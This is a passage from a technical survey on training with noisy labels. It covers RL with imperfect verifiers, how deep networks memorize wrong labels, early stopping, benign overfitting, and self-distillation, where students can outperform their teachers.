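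Some of these differences may be chance. According to the paper's algebra, correcting the rewards without adjusting the spread should leave standard GRPO unchanged. In the experiments, it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one reward model and raised it by 0.8 with the other. The drop looks more like variation between runs, although El Mansouri and colleagues read it as evidence that both adjustments are necessary. Most of the gains with real reward models are no larger than this drop.

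*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a backward correction and a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. Having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers the verifier rejects is enough to estimate that rate during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with injected false negatives that depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the improvement was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

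These methods assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) broke that assumption by filling the answer key with the model's own mistakes, so that the verifier rewarded wrong answers the model already tended to give. Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction then failed even with the true error rates, and that only rechecking the answer key helped.

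## Deep networks trained on wrong labels, 2017 to 2026

Deep neural networks can memorize almost any set of labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all of these labels. It classified 9.8% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. Another network learned 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. Training took only a little longer than with true labels.

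This result made the classical theory look irrelevant. The theory's bounds on the number of examples needed grow with the flexibility of the hypothesis class, and they give no guarantee for a class that can fit any labels. A student that minimizes disagreement with its teacher could memorize the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

A few months later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added many randomly labeled ones.

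| Images | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (true class among the network's top five guesses) |

In the experiment with digits, about 11 of every 101 labels were right, and guessing would have got 10 right. The student was about 80 percentage points more accurate than its labels.

The two designs explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' fully random labels had no relation to the images, so there was no pattern to learn. When they randomized only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, but its test error rose gradually. Rolnick and colleagues never reduced the number of correct labels, and they found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding wrong ones. They also reused the correctly labeled images for the noisy examples. No network can fit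 101 conflicting labels for one image, so the best it can do is predict the most common one. A smaller test with different images for the noisy examples gave nearly the same accuracy, so reuse was not essential.

The amount of data Rolnick and colleagues needed agrees well with the older theory. With α random labels for each correct one, the right label makes up a larger share of the labels than any particular wrong label, by 1/(1 + α). By the same reasoning as in Angluin and Laird's bound, the total number of labels needed should grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Only one label in 1 + α is certainly correct, so the number of correct labels needed should grow in proportion to 1 + α. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10. From that figure, the formula predicts about 9,300 at α = 50, and the network needed about 10,000.

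Accuracy held up when some wrong labels were more common than others, but not when the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, as the theory predicts.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

Deep networks learn regular patterns before they memorize exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on correctly labeled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, the decision boundaries also became more complicated and passed close to many more images.

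Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked a network's predictions on mislabeled images separately from those on correctly labeled ones. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, the network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but later switched to predicting their wrong labels.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that simple networks predict the true labels of most mislabeled examples before they memorize the wrong ones. After five passes through the data, the networks gave the true label for 96% of the mislabeled examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were. They had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels by then. Memorization began after 10 to 12 passes, and after 200 passes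 the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

Early stopping takes advantage of this order by ending training before the network memorizes the wrong labels. The network then disagrees with its teacher on many training examples, and it is usually right when it does. But the training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps falling as the network memorizes the wrong labels.

### Why gradient descent learns in this order

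A linear model shows the mechanism. Gradient descent on squared error fits each independent direction in the data at its own speed. If s is the direction's singular value, which measures how strongly the examples vary along it, the share of the labels' component in that direction that the model has fitted after t steps is

1 − (1 − rs²)^t

where r is the step size. Take r = 0.1, one direction with s² = 1 and another with s² = 0.01. After 20 steps, the model has fitted 88% of the first component and 2% of the second. It needs about 5,000 steps to fit 99% of the second.

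True labels mostly follow the leading directions, because images of one class share features. Random flips multiply this signal by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate, and add noise spread over all directions. The model therefore learns the signal early and most of the noise late. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes similar behavior in deep networks made only of linear layers, which learn the largest singular values first.

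Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, turned this idea into a guarantee for a nonlinear network. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The inputs form K tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true class.
- Each class is a number between −1 and 1, with a gap of at least g between classes. At most a fraction g/8 of the labels in any cluster are wrong.
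- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function. Gradient descent on squared error starts from random weights and changes only the weights into that layer.
- The number of hidden units is at least proportional to K²‖C‖⁴/λ⁴, and the radius of the clusters is at most proportional to gλ²/K². Here ‖C‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of cluster centers, and λ measures how easily the network can tell the centers apart.

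After a number of steps proportional to ‖C‖²/λ, the network almost certainly predicts the true class of every input in every cluster, including the mislabeled training examples.

With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so the theorem allows 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, it allows less than 3%. Networks can tolerate more in practice. Li and colleagues randomized half the training labels in an experiment with digits, and an early-stopped network still predicted the true label for nearly all the training examples.

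This theorem holds even if the wrong labels aren't random, as long as no cluster has too many of them. A teacher that gives every example in one small cluster the same wrong label violates this condition, even if its overall error is only 1%. The theorem then implies that the student will copy the mistake, because the same result applies when the teacher's labels are treated as the ground truth. Early stopping therefore removes scattered mistakes but not systematic ones, which the student learns as quickly as correct labels.

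Liu and colleagues proved a related result for a linear classifier that separates two noisy clouds of points using cross-entropy. At first, every example pulls on the weights with about the same strength, so the correctly labeled majority determines the direction of the weights. As the classifier learns, it fits the correctly labeled examples well and they stop pulling, while the mislabeled ones pull harder. Eventually the mislabeled examples dominate and the classifier memorizes them. Liu and colleagues' training method counters this by adding a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

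### Fitting the noise without harm

A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict almost as well as possible on new inputs. This is called benign overfitting, and it can happen when the model has many directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction and can be used to fit the wrong labels.

Suppose there are 100 training examples with 10,000 features each. Every feature is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted up by 0.07 in one class and down by 0.07 in the other. Ten of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier computes its weights by multiplying each example by its label, 1 or −1, and adding up the results.

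When this classifier scores one of the ten training examples its teacher mislabeled, that example's own contribution to the weights adds about 10,000 points for the wrong label. The other examples together add about 4,000 points for the true class, so the classifier repeats all ten mistakes. A new input has made no contribution to the weights, so its score favors the true class by about 4,000 points, with a random variation of about 1,150. The classifier therefore mislabels about one new input in 4,000.

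Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved such a result for the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule that keeps as far as possible from the nearest training examples. (Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually finds this rule if a linear rule can fit all the labels.) They assume two equally common classes with centers at μ and −μ. Inputs vary around their center in p independent directions, without extreme outliers and with enough variation in total. An adversary may choose the wrong labels, up to a small constant fraction η. For n examples and a failure probability δ, the theorem also requires, up to constant factors, that

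- p is at least n² log(n/δ) and at least n‖μ‖²
- ‖μ‖² is at least log(n/δ), and n is at least log(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier then fits every training label, and its error against new noisy labels is at most

η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p)

for some constant c. Their proof shows that the second term by itself bounds the true error. The true error therefore approaches zero, and the gain approaches the teacher's full error rate, if ‖μ‖⁴ grows faster than p. There must be enough unimportant directions to absorb the noise, but too many will drown the signal. In Chatterji and Long's simulations, adding irrelevant features first lowered the test error and then raised it again.

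*Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) extended the theory to neural networks trained by gradient descent, and *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) relaxed the assumptions about the inputs. Ordinary image networks may not meet even the weaker conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that random labels in CIFAR-10 caused harmful overfitting, though less so in wider networks, and proves that early stopping can beat fitting every label.

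### Human mistakes and random ones

These experiments all used artificial errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared artificial errors with real ones. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, with three workers labeling each CIFAR-10 photograph. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain the human labels from which Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier learned well.

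Wei and colleagues then made artificial versions with class-conditional noise, confusing the classes at the same rates as the workers did but choosing at random which photographs in each class to mislabel. They trained the same standard network on each version. The table shows the network's test error alongside the share of wrong labels in the training set. In the "worst" set, a photograph has a wrong label if any of the three workers gave it one.

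| Labels | Wrong labels | Student's error, human mistakes | Student's error, random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.0% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per photograph | 17.2% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2% | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

On CIFAR-10, human mistakes lower the student's accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the same number of random mistakes. With the majority labels, the student is about 1 point more accurate than its teacher if the mistakes are random, and 3 points less accurate if they are human. On the worst label set, the student recovers 81% of the performance gap with random mistakes and 54% with human ones.

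Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to people making mistakes on misleading photographs. A network can learn what those photographs have in common, and it memorized the human errors more easily. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where the student did worse than its teacher in both cases. Some of the apparent errors in CIFAR-100 were also defensible. For example, workers often chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, officially labeled "flatfish".

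The training method affects how much harder human mistakes are for a network to handle than random ones. Forward correction narrowed the gap on the worst set only from 9 points to 7. With Liu and colleagues' early-learning method, the network did 1.6 points better on the human mistakes than on the random ones. A stronger version, which trains two networks together, cut the error on the worst human labels from 22.3% to 8.9%. Networks can therefore resist many human mistakes, but ordinary training makes poor use of this ability.

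Language tasks show a similar contrast. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that BERT, an early language model, spent a long phase of training in which it had learned the task but had not yet memorized individual wrong labels, so the exact stopping time mattered little. But in *NoiseBench* (2024), which tests how well models find names in text, models memorized real labeling errors immediately and simulated ones only later, so with real errors there may be no safe period in which to stop training.

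### When the labels come from a model

Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, looked for the same order of learning when the teacher is a language model. The teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's Codex, was given only 50 hand-labeled examples. It then labeled the grammatical structure of a large set of sentences for T5-base, a student about 800 times smaller.

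The student learned the teacher's more accurate labels first. Partway through training, its own predictions for some sentences were better than the teacher's labels, and further training then pushed it towards those worse labels. Its final F1 score was still higher than the teacher's, at 77.2 against 74.5 on one collection of sentences and 65.6 against 62.3 on another.

Zhao used the order of learning to improve the labels. He trained a first student to find which labels were easiest to learn, trained a second on those labels and used it to relabel the rest, then trained a third on the combined set. This raised the two scores to 78.6 and 69.0. These gains over the teacher are much smaller than those seen when the label errors are random, probably because some of the teacher's mistakes were regular enough for every student to learn.

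### Language models since 2025

Recent experiments with language models show the same basic pattern, with some exceptions. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add four-digit numbers, giving them wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. Early in training, the models got the first digit of the true answer right for nearly all of the mislabeled sums. They then began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end they reproduced them almost perfectly while remaining nearly perfect on new sums.

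Du and colleagues found part of the reason inside the model. At the third of its four layers, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for only about 10%. The wrong answer replaced the correct one in the last layer. The model had kept its method for addition and learned the wrong labels as exceptions to it.

In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic memorized the wrong labels before they fitted the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order. Each training step used the whole dataset, which could let the mislabeled examples affect the weights more than the correctly labeled ones. Early stopping would do harm in such a case because it relies on the rule being easier to learn than its exceptions, which may not be true of arithmetic.

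*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested pretrained models that were small by 2026 standards. The table gives their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative after fine-tuning on randomly flipped labels.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
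| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, every student was far more accurate than its labels. At 40%, Llama-2 was still 25 points more accurate than its labels, but Qwen2 fell slightly below their 60% accuracy. Small differences in this table may be due to chance, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none. In question answering, where the wrong labels were answers to other questions, Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise but only to 73.9 at 40%.

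Fine-tuning can also make a good model worse. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data in which just 10% of the answers were wrong dramatically reduced both accuracy and safety compared with the original GPT-4o. The original model was already nearly perfect on these tasks, and a student that starts out better than its teacher has little room to improve from the teacher's labels and can get much worse.

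In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer in the answer key has a different effect, because the model earns a reward only for answers it produces itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers that the model never gives from those that it sometimes does. The first kind makes the problem useless for training, since no attempt earns a reward, while the second rewards a mistake. Even the first kind reduced the gains from training when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems. Its average score across six tests rose from 24.8 to 44.5 with 10% of the key wrong, but only to 36.1 with 50% wrong.

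The early phase appeared here too. At 50% noise, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate on both correctly and incorrectly keyed problems, but later improved much less on the incorrectly keyed ones. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the key's answer with the model's most common answer when the model's answer was stable and becoming more frequent. This raised the score from 36.1 to 44.9 when half of the key was wrong in the harmless-looking way.

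Some earlier studies reported that reinforcement learning worked almost as well with an entirely wrong answer key as with a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, training on the remaining answers gave accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct answers, which was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the required format. Training with random numbers as answers made the model worse than it had been before training.

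Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors, using a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 examples. Across five models, accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

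## Distillation and students that beat an equal teacher, 2006 to 2026

A neural network teacher can compute a probability for every class, and its student can train on all of those probabilities rather than a single label. Engineers developed this method, called distillation, to shrink large models. In 2006 Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed an ensemble, a group of models that predict together, into a single network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean revived the idea for deep networks in 2015 and named it distillation.

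The students in this work were smaller than their teachers. Distillation brought them closer to the teacher's accuracy than training on the labels alone did, but researchers generally did not expect them to surpass it. In 2018, however, researchers reported that a student could beat a teacher of the same size trained on the same examples. This method is called self-distillation, and its success seems to contradict the argument that a perfect copy gains nothing.

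### Soft labels and temperature

A hard label for a photograph of a husky is simply "dog". A soft label is a probability for each class. The network first computes a score v for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, write as

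probability of class i = exp(v_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(v_j/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the temperature. Suppose the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". At τ = 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At τ = 4, they are 53%, 32% and 15%. The order stays the same, but the higher temperature makes it much easier for the student to learn that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat. Hinton and colleagues called such information about the wrong classes "dark knowledge".

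The student usually trains on a mixture of two losses:

ξ × (loss against the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − ξ) × (loss against the original labels)

The student learns from the teacher alone when ξ (xi) is 1. When ξ is 0, it doesn't use the teacher at all, which in self-distillation means training the same model again.

### Born-again networks

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network until it converged, then started a second network with the same architecture from new random weights. They trained this student both to predict the correct labels and to match the first network's probabilities. The student could then teach a third network, and so on.

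On CIFAR-100, one such teacher had a test error of 18.25%. Its student had 17.61%, and the next two generations had 17.22% and 16.59%. The third student thus made about 9% fewer errors than the original teacher, with no new training images. Students also beat their teachers with other image architectures and with language models, although the gains shrank over successive generations.

Furlanello and colleagues asked whether dark knowledge was responsible for the students' gains. Soft labels also change how much each example counts, because an example pulls the student less strongly towards the correct class when the teacher is unsure. To isolate this effect, they trained students on the ordinary labels and weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability. In another test, they kept the teacher's soft labels but shuffled the probabilities of all the classes except the most likely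 one, so that "cat" might receive the probability meant for "wolf". They concluded that the teacher's probabilities for its predicted class and for the other classes both matter.

If self-distillation helped mainly by conveying similarities between classes, it should help most when some classes closely resemble each other. *Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018) left out CIFAR-10 because a teacher brought no significant benefit on its ten broad classes.

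### Steadier labels and shared features

Menon and colleagues (2021) explained distillation in terms of bias and variance. Suppose that 80% of photographs like the one above show dogs and 20% show wolves, and that the student currently gives "dog" a probability of 80%. With hard labels, its loss is 0.22 when the animal is a dog and 1.61 when it is a wolf. If a teacher supplies the true probabilities instead, the loss is always 0.50, which is the average of the two hard-label losses weighted by how often each animal appears. The student therefore receives the same signal on average, but with less random variation.

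A real teacher only estimates these probabilities. If it gives "dog" 60%, the loss is 0.78 every time, and training moves the student towards the wrong estimate. Soft labels help when the reduction in variance outweighs the bias they introduce.

This explains why soft labels can be better than hard ones, but not why the student should outperform the model that produced them. Allen-Zhu and Li offered an explanation of how it can, which Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) summarize in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* as a hidden form of ensembling. In Allen-Zhu and Li's stylized setting, each class has several features that identify it, and networks learn different ones depending on their random starting weights. One network might recognize cats mostly by their ears and another by their tails. A student that would have relied on tails also has to match a teacher that relies on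 ears, so it learns both and can recognize a cat whose ears are out of the picture.

That may well happen in deep networks, but it cannot be the only reason self-distillation helps. It also helps linear models with a single best solution, which have no random choice of features to combine.

### The same penalty, applied twice

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, traced the gain to regularization. The simplest example is ridge regression, which fits a linear model by minimizing the squared error plus λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared weights. As with gradient descent, the data splits into independent directions. In a direction of strength s (the squared singular value), the ridge model keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of both the signal and the noise in the labels. A student that fits the teacher's predictions with the same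 λ keeps the same fraction of what the teacher kept.

Take λ = 1 and two directions with strengths 9 and 1. The teacher keeps 90% of the strong direction and 50% of the weak one, and the student keeps 81% and 25%. The labels contain noise with variance 1 in each direction and a signal of size 2 in the strong direction only. The expected squared errors are

teacher: 0.9² + 0.5² + (0.1 × 2)² = 1.10

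student: 0.81² + 0.25² + (0.19 × 2)² = 0.86

In each line, the first two terms are the noise that remains and the last is the signal the model has lost. The student loses more signal than its teacher but removes much more noise.

Now suppose the weak direction also contains a signal of size 2. The teacher loses half of it and the student loses three quarters, so their errors become 2.10 and 3.11. Distillation increases the error here, although the model and the amount of noise are the same as before.

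Further rounds keep shrinking both directions. In the first case, the student's own student has an error of 0.84, but the error rises to 0.91 one round later and exceeds the original teacher's after five rounds of distillation. When Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on deep networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy also improved at first and then declined steadily. Accuracy on the original training labels fell as the rounds went on, as expected if each round made the model fit them less closely.

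Mobahi and colleagues compared self-distillation with early stopping by training new networks only until they reached the same training loss as each self-distilled network. The two methods gave different test performance. In their theory, each round of self-distillation widens the gap between strong and weak directions, while accepting a larger training error does not.

### Would a better-tuned teacher do as well?

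If self-distillation only strengthens the penalty, one could train the teacher with a larger λ and skip the student. In the first ridge example, the teacher does best at λ = 3, with an error of 0.875. The student's error is 0.863, so about 95% of its apparent gain came from comparing it with a badly tuned teacher.

The student still has a small advantage over the better-tuned teacher. Both keep 25% of the weak direction, but the student keeps 81% of the strong one, compared with the teacher's 75%. Applying a mild penalty twice can suppress the weak direction as much as a stronger penalty applied once, while preserving more of the strong direction.

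The mixing weight ξ allows a much larger improvement. In this example, a method that only rescales the two directions can reach an error of 0.80 at best, by keeping 80% of the strong direction and none of the weak one. One round of self-distillation achieves this with λ ≈ 0.49 and ξ ≈ 3.05. The original labels then have a weight of about −2.05, so training pushes the student toward the teacher's predictions and away from the labels.

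Pareek and colleagues proved that when every round of distillation has its own weight, r rounds can reduce the error to about 1/r of that of the best-tuned ridge model for some problems whose data has r directions. Each round adds one adjustable number, so r rounds are enough to set the shrinkage in r directions separately. These large gains require directions of different strengths and a signal that lies entirely in one of them. If all the directions are equally strong, or if the true weights are equally large in every direction, the best ridge model is already as good as any number of rounds.

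They also compared tuned models on three real datasets, choosing the penalties and mixing weights on held-out examples. On air-quality measurements, ridge had a squared error of 2.01, one round of self-distillation had 1.99, and two rounds had 1.06, which is 47% lower than ridge. Two rounds also beat ridge on a second dataset, but self-distillation did not help on the third, which measured household energy use.

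The weights behind the air-quality result were −0.9 and −16.2. With a weight of −16.2, the teacher's predictions are used to determine how the original fit should change, which is not learning from a teacher in the ordinary sense. This also requires the original labels and some held-out data.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, give an exact rule for the best weight. Let R(λ) be the teacher's error, R′(λ) its slope as λ increases, and D(λ) the average squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and those of a student with ξ = 1. Then

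best ξ = −λR′(λ) / 2D(λ)

The student should move towards the teacher's predictions if the teacher's penalty is too weak, because more regularization would reduce the teacher's error. If the penalty is too strong, the weight on the teacher's predictions should be negative. This is the case in the second ridge example, where the teacher uses λ = 1 but the best value is about 0.3. A weight of −0.93 reduces the error from 2.10 to 1.79, whereas ordinary distillation raised it to 3.11. Tuning the teacher would have reduced the error slightly more, to 1.75.

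When the teacher already uses the best penalty, the slope is zero and there is no gain at that penalty. A different penalty, with ξ tuned for it, may still give a lower error. Dang and colleagues found such an improvement on two of four datasets. The objection is mostly right about ordinary self-distillation in linear models, but a tuned mixture can sometimes do better than any tuned teacher.

### How much label noise a student can remove

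Self-distillation has more to correct when labels are wrong. Jeong and Chung show that, in classification, it roughly averages the labels of inputs with similar features. A simplified example shows why averaging twice can work when averaging once doesn't.

Suppose that 40% of dog photographs carry the label "cat". For each training photograph, the teacher's probability of "dog" is 30% of the photograph's own label plus 70% of the average label among similar dogs. The average is 0.6, so:

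| Photograph of a dog | Label | Teacher's probability of "dog" | Student's probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled correctly | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Labeled "cat" | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The teacher repeats the wrong labels, but with less confidence. Its student averages these softened labels again, which moves the predicted probabilities for the mislabeled dogs to the correct side of one half. Predictions for the correctly labeled dogs become less confident but remain correct.

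With these weights, the student beats its teacher when between 29% and 45% of labels are wrong. Below that range, the teacher alone corrects every label. Above it, two rounds of averaging are not enough.

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, proved that logistic regression has the same three regimes. They assume two equally common classes whose features are at right angles to each other, equal similarity between all training inputs in a class, and random flips. The student learns from the teacher's soft labels alone. In the middle regime, the teacher gets every mislabeled example wrong and the student gets everything right. For three settings of the penalty, from strongest to weakest, the theorem guarantees this when the share of wrong labels is

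- between 42.3% and 47.5%
- between 37.5% and 46.1%
- between 37.8% and 44.4%.

The actual ranges are wider, because the proof uses approximations. At 43% noise, the gain in any of these settings is 43 percentage points. However, the theorem treats the training set as the whole population, so all of the gain comes from correcting training examples whose wrong labels the teacher had learned.

Das and Sanghavi also measured accuracy on new photographs. They trained a linear classifier (the teacher) on the features of a fixed image network, then trained an identical classifier (the student) on the teacher's soft labels. The table gives the student's gain over the teacher, in percentage points, when labels were randomly corrupted.

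| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256 (objects) | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

Without added noise, the student was slightly worse than its teacher on all three datasets. When the researchers mislabeled CIFAR-100 images only as similar classes, such as sharks as trout, the student's gain over its teacher at 50% corruption rose to 4.19 points. Giving the original labels a negative weight raised the gain on Caltech-256 from 8.54 to 10.04 points. But teacher and student used the same untuned standard penalty, so a better teacher might have achieved some of these gains.

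More rounds help only up to a point in classification too. Jeong and Chung find that a few rounds make the model rely on groups of similar inputs, but many rounds also blend the groups together. When label noise is high, they recommend a single round in which the student trains on the teacher's two most likely classes, each with a weight of one half. This is enough if the true class is always one of the two.

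### Denoising or dark knowledge

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) compared the two explanations in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, using a setting where they could tune both models perfectly. A linear classifier separates inputs drawn from two overlapping clouds of points, and a fixed share of the labels is wrong. They derived formulas for the test error using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that physicists trust but that is not rigorous. Simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

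With no wrong labels, there is nothing to denoise, so any gain must come from the extra information in soft labels. In that case, the best student improved on the best teacher by less than 0.4 percentage points. The gains were larger with wrong labels, and nearly as large with hard labels from the teacher as with soft ones. Soft labels were clearly better in some conditions, mainly with little noise or little data, but the total gain in those conditions was small.

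The student gained most with an intermediate amount of data. With very few examples, the teacher's labels are too poor to help, and with very many, the teacher has already averaged out most of the noise. Takanami and colleagues saw part of this pattern when they trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs with 40% of labels flipped. With features from a fixed image network, the student gained about 5 points at intermediate sample sizes and almost nothing with the most data.

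The teacher was already optimally tuned, so these gains also partly rebut the tuning objection. They don't explain why born-again networks gained 1.66 points over three generations without added noise. Allen-Zhu and Li propose that deep networks can learn new features from a teacher, which linear classifiers on fixed features can't do. Furlanello and colleagues' teachers may also have been imperfectly regularized, which is hard to rule out for a deep network.

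### Whether failing to copy helps

In all these examples, the student gains by not matching its teacher. Stanton and colleagues found that deep students often differ considerably from their teachers, even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. They identified optimization as a main cause, because training does not find the matching weights that exist. In their experiments with synthetic images, a student that agreed more closely with an equal teacher could lose its advantage. Similarly, Furlanello and colleagues found that born-again students that shared layers with their teachers, or were penalized for differences in internal activations, did slightly worse than ones that matched only the teacher's probabilities.

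Disagreeing with the teacher does not in itself make a student better. When Stanton and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, students that agreed with it more closely were slightly more accurate. An ensemble is better than its student, so the student has more to lose by departing from it.

In the ridge example, disagreeing more with the teacher does not make the student better. When the signal lies only in the strong direction, the average squared difference between student and teacher is 0.10, and the student beats the teacher. When the weak direction also contains signal, the difference is 0.35, and the student does much worse than the teacher. A regularized student drops whatever is weak in the data, signal or noise, so failing to copy the teacher helps when the student drops mostly noise.

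### Language models that teach themselves

In recent work on language models, "self-distillation" usually means something different. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) defines it as training in which one model is both teacher and student, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer without that information, and training moves its probabilities for each successive piece of text towards the teacher's. The two have the same weights, but the teacher is not the student's equal because it has more information about the question.

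The kind of extra information the teacher gets makes a large difference. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave the teacher either a reference solution or a step-by-step critique of the student's own attempt. The student scored 5.27 points higher with the critique. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities only where the reasoning went wrong, so the student could correct mistakes without disturbing what it already did well.

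*Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer to the original puzzle, because its teacher has no information that the student will lack when in use. The paper describes a model that answers questions about images. The teacher and student have identical weights throughout training, but the teacher sees the clean image and the student sees a corrupted copy. Adding noise to the student's images raised the model's score from 73.2 to 77.1. The student cannot simply repeat the teacher's computation on a corrupted image, so it may have to find other evidence for the same answer.

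*SelFusion* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words over several passes. Distilling from a pretrained teacher of the same kind did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, but a modified form of self-distillation did.

A teacher model can also improve while it trains a student. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher's weights follow the student's, and the student eventually becomes more accurate than the initial teacher. The method also worked well with a frozen teacher, but not as well.

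Systematic errors remain a problem because a teacher and student with the same weights tend to make the same ones. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) therefore suggests that examples where the two disagree may be more useful for training than those where they agree. *GATES* (2026) has the teacher read a reference document and uses agreement among its answers to decide what the student should learn from, though the teacher can still misread the document. Fine-tuning the *GATES* student on answers alone, without the reasoning that led to them, reduced its accuracy to between 10% and 12%.

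## Correction by correctly labelled neighbours, 2004 to 2024

Another way to stop a student from copying its teacher is to make the student's inputs harder to read. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, did this with photographs. Their method, Noisy Student, works as follows:

1. Train a teacher on labeled photographs.
2. Use the teacher to label a large collection of unlabeled photographs.
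3. Train a student of the same size or larger on both collections. During training, distort its photographs and randomly switch off parts of the network.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

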